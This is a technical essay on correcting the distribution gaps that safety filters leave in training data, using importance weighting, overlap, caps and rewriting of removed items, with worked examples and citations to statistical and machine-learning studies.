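Thomas and colleagues oversampled older men from Norwegian prostate cancer records, then tried to recover the original result with weights based on age. They compared weights from a logistic classifier with weights computed directly from the observed age distributions. The classifier's weights gave the lowest error in all but the smallest datasets, though they tended to correct too little. When the researchers reweighted all 81,429 records to match the ages of Norwegian men in general, the effective sample size was 52,481 with the classifier and 13,063 with the direct method.

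Thomas and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have stabilised the weights by making the density ratio smoother, but they did not test this. The explanation fits OpenAI's preference for a simple classifier. However, the records needed correction only for age, and a classifier that works well on one variable may not work well on the hundreds of numbers that describe an image.

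## When nothing comparable survives the filter

Calibration, cross-fitting and balancing all improve the weights on items that survived the filter. If a filter for sexual content removes every photo of a mother breastfeeding, no such photo is left to weight, even with a perfect classifier. Medical researchers call this a lack of overlap, or a violation of positivity. The right response depends on whether the filter could never have let such a photo through or happened to remove them all by chance.

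### Structural and practical gaps

In *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish structural violations of positivity, which come from systematic differences between the groups, from random ones, which come from chance in a limited sample or from a poor propensity model. Other researchers call random violations practical. After a safety filter, a gap is structural if items of some kind had zero probability of being kept, and practical if the probability was above zero but few or none happened to survive.

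Suppose a dataset contains 200 harmless photos of surgical scars, and the filter keeps 1% of such photos. On average two survive, and there is a 13% chance that none do. Collecting ten times as much data from the same source would leave about 20, but it would not add any breastfeeding photos if the filter has no chance of keeping them.

The number of survivors alone can't always show which kind of gap it is. If none of 300 photos survived, the keep probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Developers have an advantage over medical researchers because they can run the filter again on more photos of the same kind and see how far the scores lie above the threshold. If some fall just above it, a larger collection will probably contain a few that pass. If thousands of photos all score far above it, the gap is almost certainly structural.

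Whether anything comparable survives also depends on how finely the developer describes the images. With a detailed enough description, a fixed threshold gives every removed image a keep probability of zero. Developers therefore have to judge whether the surviving images in a group are similar enough to the removed ones to stand in for them.

A source classifier that groups photos too broadly can hide a gap. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photos of mothers with babies, and the filter removes exactly the 300 that show breastfeeding. If the classifier can't distinguish breastfeeding from other photos of mothers and babies, it estimates a keep probability of 0.7 for all of them, so each of the 700 survivors gets a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The weighted total is 1,000, so a balance check on "mother and baby" passes. But photos of bottle-feeding now count for 43% more than before, and breastfeeding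 is still absent. A weight of 1.43 is not extreme, so small weights are not evidence of good overlap.

If the classifier does recognise breastfeeding, the gap lowers the average weight. Correct weights average 1 over the filtered data only when every kind of item in the target can survive the filter. Otherwise, they average the share of the target made up of kinds that can survive. If the filter has removed every item of kinds that made up 2% of the unfiltered data, correct weights average 0.98. In the extreme case, where the classifier has learned the filter's exact rule, all weights equal r and the shortfall, 1 – r, is the entire share of the data that the filter removed. Poor calibration can also move the average, so a shortfall is a good reason to look for missing kinds but doesn't prove there are any.

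Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, describe three levels of the problem:

- **No coverage:** The target contains something that the data cannot contain. The density ratio doesn't exist there, and the standard remedies are to restrict the target or to report bounds.
- **Thin overlap:** The ratio exists everywhere but can grow without limit. Researchers usually respond by limiting the weights, which costs some bias.
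- **Singularity:** The two distributions share nothing, or lie on separate lower-dimensional sets, so there is no ratio to estimate. Remedies include smoothing the distributions or building intermediate ones.

A filtered dataset can't be singular with respect to the unfiltered one, because it is a subset of it. It can easily have the other two problems at once, and they need different treatment. Liu and colleagues point out that methods that use the data to choose a cut-off or cap, so that the resulting bias vanishes as the data grow, work only for random violations. The survey concerns sequences, where data that never contain a particular step can't cover any sequence that includes it. The same problem arises with filtered training episodes.

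### What weighted training optimises when items are missing

Machine-learning researchers call weighting by a density ratio importance weighting. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, worked out what it does when the training data don't cover the target. The loss on the target has two parts:

target loss = loss on covered items + loss on missing items

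Even with perfect weights, the weighted training loss equals only the part of the target loss that comes from kinds of data that survive the filter. Losses are positive, so the weighted loss always understates the loss on the target. A generative model that fits the weighted data perfectly will learn the unfiltered distribution without the missing kinds, and with everything else scaled up proportionally. If the missing kinds made up 2% of the unfiltered data, everything else becomes about 2% more common.

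How the model handles a missing kind then depends on how it generalises. Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has to label points red or blue in a two-by-two grid of squares. The training data cover only the left two squares, red on top and blue below. In one version, the squares on the right have the same colours as their neighbours, and a classifier trained with importance weights does very well by extending the boundary to the right. In the other version, the colours on the right are swapped, so the classifier learns the same boundary but gets half the target wrong, which is no better than guessing. The training data are identical in both versions, so no weighting of them could distinguish the two.

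Their remedy needs a small validation set from the target. They first use an outlier detector to separate the validation items that the training data cover from those they don't. The covered ones help to set the weights, as usual, and the uncovered ones join the training data directly. If α is the share of the target that the training data cover, the new objective is

α · (weighted loss on the training data) + (1 – α) · (average loss on the uncovered items)

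This equals the target loss whether or not the training data cover the whole target. After a safety filter, though, the uncovered items are ones the filter removed, so the method puts some of them back. A developer can do that only after checking that they are harmless. The proof also assumes that the split between covered and uncovered items is right, and Fang and colleagues call this the hardest part of the method. They add that existing statistical tests can show that two datasets differ but are not good at showing whether one lacks something the other contains.

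### Why overlap gets harder with more features

Medical researchers often measure many characteristics to avoid missing a confounder. But the more they measure, the better they can predict who received the treatment, and the closer some propensity scores come to 0 or 1. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues quantified this trade-off in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (2017; journal publication 2021). They studied strict overlap, the condition that every propensity score lies between η and 1 – η for some η above zero. Many modern estimators need this condition for their guarantees.

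D'Amour and colleagues proved that strict overlap limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. For two equally large groups and p independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average difference between the groups' means is at most

√(1 / (η(1 – η)) – 4) / √p

With η = 0.1, this is 2.67/√p, so the groups can differ by at most 0.84 standard deviations on average with 10 features, 0.27 with 100, and 0.08 with 1,000. A researcher who measures 1,000 unrelated characteristics and assumes that everyone had at least a 10% chance of each treatment is therefore also assuming that the groups were almost alike before treatment. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this a strong requirement for observational studies with many covariates.

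The bound is looser for a safety filter. Weights on surviving items become large only when e, the chance of surviving, is close to 0, so the developer needs no upper limit on e. Suppose a filter removes 5% of the items, and every kind of item has at least a 1% chance of surviving. By the same reasoning, removed and surviving items can then differ by up to about 43/√p standard deviations on average, where p is the number of features. With 500 independent features, the bound is 1.9 standard deviations, which rules out very little. But the features of images and text are correlated, and if a few underlying factors explain most of the variation, the bound may hardly shrink as features are added.

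Another result in the paper is that, under strict overlap, no classifier can tell treated from untreated people with an accuracy above 1 – η. A safety filter is a classifier that separates removed from surviving items without error, so η must be zero for any features detailed enough to reproduce its decisions. The pixels of an image or the full text of a document are that detailed, because the filter works from them. The ceiling of 1 – r/2 still holds for the source classifier, which has the harder task of telling filtered from unfiltered data.

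Even a less demanding kind of overlap is difficult to obtain with a moderate number of features. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) discusses "interpolation overlap", which requires every treated patient to lie within the region spanned by the untreated ones, and vice versa. Researchers can then estimate missing outcomes by interpolating between patients instead of extrapolating beyond them.

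Medical researchers often respond to poor overlap by trimming, which means dropping people whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. D'Amour and colleagues showed that if researchers keep only scores between η and 1 − η, the share of people left is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η. For example, if a classifier can predict treatment with 99% accuracy and η is 0.1, at most 10% of the people remain. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for methods that change the features instead, by removing information about how people came to be treated. OpenAI's simple source classifier does something similar, but it risks hiding gaps like the one in the breastfeeding example.

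Wu, Inouye and Xie (2025), in *Generative Flows for Potential Outcomes and Counterfactuals*, give an example of how little weights can achieve when overlap is poor. They used inverse probability weights to train a generative model of treatment outcomes and tested it on four partly simulated datasets. In one, the IBM benchmark, with 1,000 people and 177 covariates, treatment was very predictable, and the propensity model had a c statistic (AUC) of 0.948. About 37% of the estimated propensity scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99, and they clipped these scores to those limits.

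Weighting the IBM data reduced the largest difference between the groups on any covariate from 1.28 standard deviations to only 1.05. In the other three datasets, the largest difference was below 0.5 even before weighting. Wu and colleagues concluded that increasing the weights on the IBM data would have raised the variance without restoring overlap.

Yet on the same IBM data, weighting cut the model's error from 0.97 to 0.40 when predicting the outcomes of treatments people had actually received. A developer could likewise see better test scores after reweighting even though a large gap remained in the data.

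### Narrowing the filter

The most direct way to close a gap is to stop removing the harmless items, as OpenAI did when it loosened its filters for DALL·E 3, though it published no figures for the effect. More of the safety work then has to happen later. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced racy images, especially of women, in response to harmless prompts. OpenAI did not say whether the looser filters had contributed. It added a classifier that checks each image and, if necessary, has the model generate it again while steering away from such content. This reduced the rate of racy images to 0.7% on a set of prompts designed to provoke them.

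Stability AI loosened a filter after its users complained. The company had removed adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator released in 2022, using a detector made by LAION, which had assembled the underlying dataset. A model card on Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base* page describes the threshold, an unsafe score of 0.1, as conservative. If that score were a calibrated probability, the filter would have removed even images that were 85% likely to be harmless.

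According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", and users had to work harder to get good images of people. For version 2.1, the company made the filter less aggressive and fine-tuned the 2.0 model on the new selection. It reported better images of people, with improved anatomy and hands, but gave no measurements, and it attributed the changes partly to more data and more training. The announcement is good evidence that the first filter removed many people, but weaker evidence that loosening it improved the images.

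For text, a developer can narrow the filter by removing parts of a document instead of the whole. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this by trying to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving knowledge of biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. One version left the medical tokens in the input but excluded them from the training loss, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. The other also excluded them from the loss, but replaced each one with a placeholder in the input.

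Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on data with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology ability less than filtering documents did. Filtering tokens also suppressed medical ability more strongly. Training on unfiltered data would take only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the medical performance of the largest model trained with placeholders, and about 1/30 to match that of the model trained with document filtering.

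Token filtering still slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject nearest to the filter's boundary. It also needs labels for individual tokens, which are much harder to get than labels for documents. Rathi and Radford derived their token labels from the internal activity of another language model, then trained a smaller classifier to reproduce them. On test data, this classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.894, compared with 0.941 for their document classifier. The method helps only where harmful and harmless material can be separated within a document. It can filter a few words out of a news report that mentions a pathogen once and leave the subject intact, but it can't separate the material in a chemistry lesson where every step has both harmless and dangerous uses.

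### Rewriting removed items

Statisticians often use imputation, which fills in missing survey answers with predictions rather than making the people who answered count for more, as weighting does. The closest equivalent after a safety filter is to replace a removed document with a harmless version. A developer is better placed to do this than a survey statistician, because the original document still exists and a model can work from it.

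In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite unsafe ones, adding context and explanations, which produced more than 100 billion tokens of new text. They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, gave each model safety training, and fine-tuned it on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

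| Training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All the raw data | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of documents that scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on documents that scored 4 or 5 as well | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons as well | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest documents made the models easier to attack, which Maini and colleagues attribute to a lack of exposure to unsafe patterns. Adding the rewritten documents more than reversed this effect. These results suggest that rewriting can make a model safer than strict filtering does, but the researchers did not measure whether it restores the original mix of subjects and styles.

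In one example from Maini and colleagues, the original is a web page with a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, a short caption and an empty comment section. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. It keeps the subject but has a completely different format, and its opening mentions neither Duluth nor 1920. A developer who rewrites many documents this way would have too many gentle explanations and too few archive pages. Maini and colleagues used 12 kinds of prompt, from podcasts to classroom lectures, to add variety. A developer who wants to restore the original mix could instead ask for each document's original format, then compare the mix of formats before and after.

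Maini and colleagues also did not rewrite the worst documents, those that scored 4 or 5, and turned them into refusals and moral lessons instead. This is reasonable for safety, but any harmless subject that appeared mainly in those documents is still missing in its ordinary form.

### Collecting new data or reporting the gap

Developers can also look for the missing kind of data elsewhere. For example, they could license breastfeeding photos from medical publishers and health charities. The filter would remove these photos too, so they would have to bypass it, and someone would have to check them by another method. The new photos may also differ from the originals. Photos from a health campaign tend to be well lit and carefully posed, and a model trained on them may learn that breastfeeding happens mainly in clinics. The developer can weight the new photos using the logic of Fang and colleagues'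 formula. If the target should contain 20,000 items of the missing kind and the developer finds 4,000, each needs a weight of 5.

If none of these remedies is practical, the developer can restrict the target to the kinds of examples that survive the filter and state that restriction. Liu and colleagues recommend much the same to medical researchers, who can estimate a treatment's effect for a population in which overlap holds when they can't estimate it for everyone. This requires no extra work in training, but the model still gets no examples of the missing kinds.

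A developer can sometimes bound the effect. Suppose the missing kinds made up 2% of the unfiltered data, and the model gives acceptable answers to 70% of questions about everything else. Its rate over the original mix must lie between 68.6%, if it fails every question about the missing kinds, and 70.6%, if it fails none. The bounds are narrow because the missing share is small. For people who ask only about the missing kinds, the rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

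Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset should come with a "data safety report card". Theirs gives the distribution of harmfulness scores and the frequency of harmful phrases in 14 categories. This describes the harmful material that remains, so a developer would need to add a list of the kinds of harmless text that the filter removed entirely or almost entirely, with each kind's share of the dataset before filtering.

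### Keeping some borderline items at random

Developers can also prevent gaps by making the filter partly random. D'Amour and colleagues note that overlap holds automatically in a randomized trial, because chance decides who gets the treatment. A filter could similarly keep a random sample of borderline items and record each item's probability of being kept. The correct weight is then the inverse of that probability, as in Horvitz and Thompson's surveys, so developers don't have to estimate it. The sample also covers the whole range of borderline items, not just the low-scoring ones that pass a fixed threshold.

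OpenAI used a noisy threshold for a different purpose when it selected web pages for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It favoured pages that a classifier rated as high in quality but let some low-rated ones through by chance. To see how such a rule behaves, suppose that a page with a quality score of s, from 0 to 1, survives with probability

(2 – s)⁻⁹

A page with a score of 1 always survives. The probability of survival is 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at 0. Every page has some chance of surviving, so there is no structural gap, but there can still be a practical one. Of 1,000 pages with a score of 0, about two survive on average, and there is a 14% chance that none do. Each survivor would need a weight of 512.

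With a safety filter, this rule would be unsafe if the developer applied the inverse weights without further checks. If the filter keeps a tenth of the borderline items and the developer gives each a weight of 10, the harmful ones that remain have, on average, the same total weight as all the harmful borderline items had before filtering. Fewer distinct harmful items remain, but Friedrich and colleagues' experiments with image generators suggest that the proportion of harmful items matters more than their number.

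People therefore need to review the random sample before it enters the training data. Suppose a filter flags 600,000 borderline images, and reviewers have time to check a random 5%, or 30,000. If they find 24,000 harmless images and return those with a weight of 20, the images count as 480,000, which is an unbiased estimate of the number of harmless images in the whole borderline group. This method directly targets the harmless part of the unfiltered data, without a source classifier or an estimate of h(x). However, it requires a lot of reviewing, and the weights multiply any mistakes. If the reviewers wrongly approve 60 of the 6,000 harmful images in the sample, those count as 1,200.

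None of this applies to clearly harmful items. The harmless target excludes them, so their absence needs no correction. Keeping 1 in 512 of them with a weight of 512 would, on average, undo the filter. Keeping that sample without the extra weight is still risky, because models that learn efficiently might need only a few examples, as Rathi and Radford note in discussing mislabelled data. Some material, such as images of child sexual abuse, is also illegal to possess in any quantity.

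## Handling extreme weights

When only a few items of one kind survive the filter, weights can in principle restore that kind's share of the data, but each survivor may need a very large weight. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, 1,500 of them on beaches, and the filter removes 99% of the beach images and nothing else. That leaves 15 beach images and 8,500 others, so the overall keep rate r is 0.8515. Each surviving beach image gets a weight of 0.8515/0.01 = 85.15 and every other image gets 0.8515, so beach images again make up 15% of the weighted data.

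These weights are correct, but each of the 15 images now carries 1% of the total weight. Developers train models on small batches of data, and if each batch held 256 random images, about 64% of batches would contain no beach image. In a batch with one, that image would carry 28% of the weight. The model would therefore learn nothing about beaches from most batches and a lot from a single picture in others. Drawing images in proportion to their weights would smooth this out, but the model would then train on the same 15 pictures repeatedly.

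### Effective sample size

A standard measure of this problem is the effective sample size, the equivalent number of equally weighted items:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the values have variance σ², an equally weighted average of m items has variance σ²/m. A weighted average has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula. It assumes that the values vary as much among heavily weighted items as among the rest.

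For the beach dataset, the sum of the weights is 8,515 and the sum of their squares is about 114,900, so the effective sample size is about 631. Without weights it would be 8,515.

The effective sample size of 631 applies to averages over the whole dataset. For a question about beach images alone, it is 15, and changing the weights cannot raise it. For a question about the other images, it is 8,500. These figures follow from the weights being equal within each group.

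### Stabilizing and capping

Stabilizing the weights is a common first remedy in medicine, but the weights in this example are already stabilized, and a beach image still counts 100 times as much as any other. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved*, note that weights in medical studies can also stay extremely large after stabilizing. In *Estimation of the marginal effect of regular drug use on multiple sclerosis*, a study of Iranian patients, some stabilized weights exceeded 1,000,000.

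A cap replaces every weight above some limit with that limit. Medical researchers usually call this truncation. In 2008 Cole and Hernán suggested trying a series of truncation levels and tabulating the results, so readers can see how precision and bias change together.

The table does this for the beach dataset. Its last two columns give the typical error (root mean squared error) in estimating how many of the original images show women and how many show the sea. Women appear in 60% of the beach images and 50% of the others, while the sea appears in 90% of the beach images and 10% of the others. The calculation treats the 15 survivors as a random sample of the beach images, which makes the larger weights look more accurate than they are.

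| Largest weight allowed | Beach images in the weighted data | Effective sample size | Error for women, percentage points | Error for the sea, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 15.0% | 631 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 9.4% | 1,461 | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| 25 | 4.9% | 3,730 | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 7,122 | 1.4 | 10.4 |
| No weights at all | 0.2% | 8,515 | 1.6 | 11.9 |

Capping the weights at 10 raises the effective sample size to about 7,120, but leaves beach scenes at 2% of the weighted data instead of 15%. The cap reduces variance but brings back the bias that the weights should remove, so whether it helps depends on the feature being estimated. Women are nearly as common in the other images as in beach scenes, so a cap makes the estimate of how often they appear steadier and adds little bias. The sea appears mostly in beach scenes, so any cap makes the estimate of how often it appears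 much worse.

A medical researcher who needs one average can choose a cap on the weights that suits that estimate. A generative model has to learn about many subjects, such as women and the sea, from the same weights, and a cap that suits one subject may not suit another. A developer who chose weights only to maximize the effective sample size would end up weighting every example equally, which is the same as not reweighting.

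*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure of this bias that developers can compute for any cap. It is the amount by which each weight exceeds the cap, averaged over the filtered data. For a cap of 10, this is 15 × 75.15 / 8,515, or about 0.132, so the cap discards 13.2% of the target distribution, all of it beach scenes.

More data doesn't remove this bias if the cap stays fixed, as *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* points out for truncated propensity scores. With ten times as many images, 150 beach images would remain after filtering, but a cap of 10 would still leave them at 2%. In 2008 Ionides proposed a cap that grows with the data: √n times the average weight, where n is the number of items. This cap is about 92 for the beach dataset, too high to change any weight, and would be 10,000 for 100 million images.

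Researchers often set caps by percentile instead, which can fail after a filter. The 15 beach images are 0.18% of the survivors, so the 99th percentile of the weights is 0.8515, the weight of every other image. A cap at that level gives every image the same weight and undoes the correction, while a cap at the 99.9th percentile changes no weights.

### When a cap corrects an error

Large weights in medical studies often come from a bad propensity model, and capping them can then reduce bias as well as variance. Lee and colleagues tested capping, which they call "weight trimming", in the simulations described earlier, with caps from the 99th percentile down to the 50th. The table gives the average error in the estimated treatment effect in their hardest scenario.

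| Propensity model | No cap | Best cap | Percentile of the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 30.3% | 6.5% | 87th |
| Random forests | 11.6% | 9.0% | 92nd |

Capping the weights never helped boosted trees. When the logistic model had the right form, capping didn't reduce bias much for any method, and it increased bias for the tree-based methods. Setting the cap below the best level substantially increased bias in every case.

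Lee and colleagues could find the best cap because they knew the true treatment effect. The best percentile for the cap differed between scenarios, and researchers could not have identified it from a real dataset. Lee and colleagues concluded that researchers should focus on improving the propensity model and rely less on caps.

### Dropping items

Researchers can leave out people with extreme propensity scores instead of capping their weights. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) worked out which part of a sample gives the most precise estimate of a treatment effect. Under some conditions, the best choice depends only on the propensity score. Dropping everyone with a score below 0.1 or above 0.9 is a good approximation for a wide range of distributions. The published version, *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects* (2009), made this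 a popular rule of thumb.

Crump and colleagues applied their method to a well-known dataset on job training, in which most of the comparison group had little in common with the trainees. The method dropped 2,363 of the 2,675 people and reduced the variance by a factor of 160,000. The resulting estimate describes only the remaining 312 people. Crump and colleagues said openly that they had no special interest in this smaller group and turned to it because the data couldn't support precise conclusions about everyone.

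The rule of dropping items with scores outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 makes no sense for a safety filter unless the developer changes it. Beach images have a keep probability of 0.01 and all the others have 1, so the rule would delete the whole dataset. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, warn of a milder form of this problem in medicine, where the rule can discard most of a sample if one treatment group is much larger than the other. Safety filtering nearly always produces a similar imbalance, with far more items kept than removed.

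Only low keep probabilities cause large weights, so a developer needs only the lower limit. Liu and colleagues describe such one-sided rules and generally recommend a limit between 0.05 and 0.2. Any limit in that range would drop all 15 beach images. That would be a poor result if the developer wants the model to draw beaches, but a reasonable one if the images turn out to be harmful and the filter missed them.

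Liu and colleagues stress that truncation keeps the original target but introduces some bias, while dropping people changes the target. The difference is smaller in training, because a model trained with weights capped at 10 learns a distribution in which 2% of images show beaches, whatever target the developer intended.

### Overlap weights

Li and colleagues showed that these methods all use weights of the same form:

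weight = g(x) / e(x)

Here g(x) is the factor by which the developer scales the share of each kind of item in the unfiltered data. The weight for the harmless part of the data also has this form, with g(x) equal to the chance that an item is harmless. Overlap weights set g(x) to e(x) · (1 – e(x)), which gives each surviving item a weight of 1 – e(x). The table compares these choices of g(x) for the beach dataset.

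| Method | g for beach images | g for other images | Beach images in the weighted data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1 | 1 | 15% | 631 |
| Cap of 10 | 0.117 | 1 | 2% | 7,122 |
| Dropping items with e below 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 8,500 |
| Overlap weights | 0.0099 | 0 | 100% | 15 |

Overlap weights are attractive in medicine partly because they never exceed 1. Li and colleagues also proved that, in large samples, they give the smallest variance of any weights of this form, provided that outcomes vary equally in both groups. When the propensity model is an ordinary logistic regression, overlap weights also balance the average of every feature exactly. This follows from the equation described earlier, in which (A – e(x)) · x averages zero. Survivors contribute (1 – e(x)) · x to that average and removed items contribute –e(x) · x. Because these contributions cancel,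 the survivors weighted by 1 – e(x) match the removed items weighted by e(x).

But this balance applies to data at the filter's borderline, which is a poor target for a general model, as the table shows. When medical researchers use overlap weights, Lu and colleagues suggest comparing the result with that from full inverse weights, because a large gap is a reason to think harder about poor overlap and which patients matter.

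For filtering, a developer could adapt a variant that Liu and colleagues describe, splitting 1/e into 1 + (1 – e)/e, as before, and replacing only the second part with a bounded quantity. One option, based on overlap weighting, is 4(1 – e)², which equals (1 – e)/e when the filter keeps half of the items. The total weight then never exceeds 5. This works for moderate skews, but in the beach dataset it would raise beach scenes only from 0.2% to 0.9%.

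### Pareto smoothing

Cutting all the largest weights to the same value discards the differences between them. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, replace them with values from a smooth curve instead. Their method has four main steps for a set of n weights:

1. Take the largest weights, either a fifth of them or 3√n of them, whichever is fewer.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to these weights. This is a standard curve for extreme values, and its parameter k describes how slowly the curve falls off.
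3. Replace each of the largest weights with the value that the fitted curve predicts for its rank.
4. Reduce any smoothed weight that exceeds the largest original weight to that weight.

The estimate of k also indicates how far to trust the weights. Below 0.5, the weights have a finite variance and ordinary averages are reliable, although plain weighting gets much less accurate as k approaches 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.7, the variance is infinite, but smoothed weights still gave useful results in the researchers' simulations. Above 0.7, Vehtari and colleagues recommend a warning, because errors shrink too slowly as data accumulate. At 1 or more, the weights have no finite mean either.

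Weights can have infinite variance even in ordinary problems. In one of the researchers' examples, the target and the available data follow exponential distributions whose widths differ by a factor of three. The plain weighted estimate still jumped suddenly after 100,000 draws, while the capped and smoothed estimates were steadier. Smoothing also caused less bias than Ionides's cap.

For a filtered dataset, k is probably more useful than the smoothing. The method assumes that the largest weights lie on a continuous curve, as they might with a linear probe. In the beach dataset, it would use the largest 277 weights, of which 15 are 85.15 and 262 are 0.8515. Smoothing would give the 15 beach images different weights for no reason and might raise the weights of images that don't show beaches. A low k doesn't prove that overlap is good, because k doesn't account for kinds of image that the filter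 removed completely.

### How many items are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how much data weighting needs. In words, the required number of items grows exponentially with the distance between the target and the available data:

n ≈ exp(D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it equals the average logarithm of the correct weight over the unfiltered data. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, if the logarithm of the weight usually stays close to its average, a sample much larger than exp(D) is enough for an accurate estimate and a much smaller one is not.

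D adds up across independent features. If a filter skews 20 independent features and each contributes 0.5, D is 10 and the required sample size is about 22,000. With 40 such features, the required sample size is about 485 million. This is another reason to limit how much detail the source classifier uses.

The beach dataset shows why the condition on the logarithm matters. D is 0.15 × ln 85.15 + 0.85 × ln 0.8515, or 0.53, so exp(D) is 1.7, but two images are clearly not enough. The formula fails because the logarithm is 4.4 for beach images and –0.16 for everything else, so it is rarely near its average. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the full theorem is more precise than the simple threshold it is known for.

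Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate result for rare events that fits this case better. To estimate the share of one kind of item accurately, the sample must be much larger than exp(D) computed for that kind alone. For beach images this is 8,515/15, or about 568, the number of filtered images per surviving beach image. The dataset is 15 times that size, so the estimated share has a relative standard error of about 1/√15, or 26%. Reducing the error to 5% would take 400 surviving beach images, which requires a filtered dataset of about 227,000 images.

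The effective sample size depends on how one measures the distance between distributions. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects the usual formula to the chi-square divergence, which depends on the squares of the weights. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes dividing n by exp(D) instead. For the beach dataset, this gives about 5,000 rather than 631. The model has only 15 beach images to learn from, which neither number reflects, so developers should also count the remaining images in each important group.

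### What the choice of weights changed in practice

*Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (Saputra, 2026) compares several kinds of weight on records of 1,820 Open University students. By day 30 of their course, 1,624 had submitted an assessment and 196 had not. Saputra used weights based on age, education and other background variables to compare how often each group went on to pass. The largest inverse weight was 38.64. In the table, imbalance is the largest difference between the groups on any variable, in standard deviations.

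| Weights | Difference in pass rate, percentage points | Effective sample size, all students | Effective sample size, the 196 non-submitters | Largest imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 1,820 | 196 | 0.51 |
| Inverse probability | 38.6 | 510 | 134 | 0.12 |
| Overlap | 32.6 | 650 | 192 | 0.02 |

Limiting propensity scores to between 0.05 and 0.95 changed the inverse-weighted estimate only from 38.6 to 38.1. Limits of 0.1 and 0.9 changed the weights of 1,101 students but lowered the estimate only to 37.7. Switching to overlap weights changed it by six points. Saputra doesn't attribute that gap to a single cause, but notes that overlap weights describe a different group of students. In this study, the choice of target population affected the estimate more than the choice of limits.

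The effective sample size for all students is also misleading here. Most of the drop from 1,820 to 510 comes from the non-submitters having much larger weights on average, because they are the smaller group. The loss within each group is far smaller. For example, the 1,624 submitters have an effective sample size of 1,604. The same happens with beach images and the rest of the beach dataset, so it's worth computing the effective sample size for each group separately.

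*Association between asthma and juvenile idiopathic arthritis in children* found that capping weights had similarly small effects in a much larger sample. A cap of 30 raised the effective sample size from 16.3% to 19.7% of the original and changed the odds ratio, which measures the strength of the association, only from 2.10 to 2.18.

The experiment by Malmir and colleagues at Meta is closer to reweighted training. They wanted to predict how often users would click on advertisements chosen by a new ranking system, using records from the old one. They trained a classifier to tell which system had chosen an advertisement, then used weights derived from its output in the training loss of a model that predicts clicks. In simulations where the systems chose very different advertisements, the weights reduced the average error in predicted click rates from 7.20% to 2.65%. Where the choices were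 similar, the weights increased the error from 1.59% to 1.86%.

These results used a cap of 100. Caps of 10 and 20 gave almost the same error at every level of overlap, probably because few weights were larger than 10. A cap of 1, which prevents any increase in an item's influence, did little better than not weighting at all when overlap was poor. Although a cap of 10 made little difference in Meta's simulations, it would remove most of the correction from the beach dataset.

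### Finding the cause before setting a cap

A developer who finds extreme weights should check the classifier and the overlap before considering a cap. Robins and colleagues traced one enormous weight to a single survey respondent. That weight was an error, and although a cap would have reduced it, a better model would have been preferable. The weight of 85.15 in the beach dataset is correct, and a cap would only hide the fact that the filter removed almost every beach image.

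The developer can often tell these cases apart by finding what the most heavily weighted items have in common and counting such items before and after filtering. If 15 of 1,500 survived, the large weight is right and the problem is poor overlap. If 1,400 survived, the weight should be close to 1 and the classifier is wrong. The developer should also check whether the heavily weighted items are harmful ones that the filter missed, since those should be removed regardless of their weight.

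When overlap is poor, recovering a few removed items can help more than any cap on the weights. Suppose reviewers find 135 harmless images among the removed beach images and put them back. The dataset then has 150 beach images, and each needs a weight of only 8.65. Beach scenes still make up 15% of the weighted data, and the effective sample size rises from 631 to about 4,260.

If large weights remain after these checks, capping them may be the best remaining option. Lee and colleagues warn that, without guidance on the right level, people could choose a cap because it gives the result they want. Developers should therefore fix the cap before training, as with the weights. They should choose it using a table that shows how well each of several caps balances important features.

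## Whether weights change what the trained model learns

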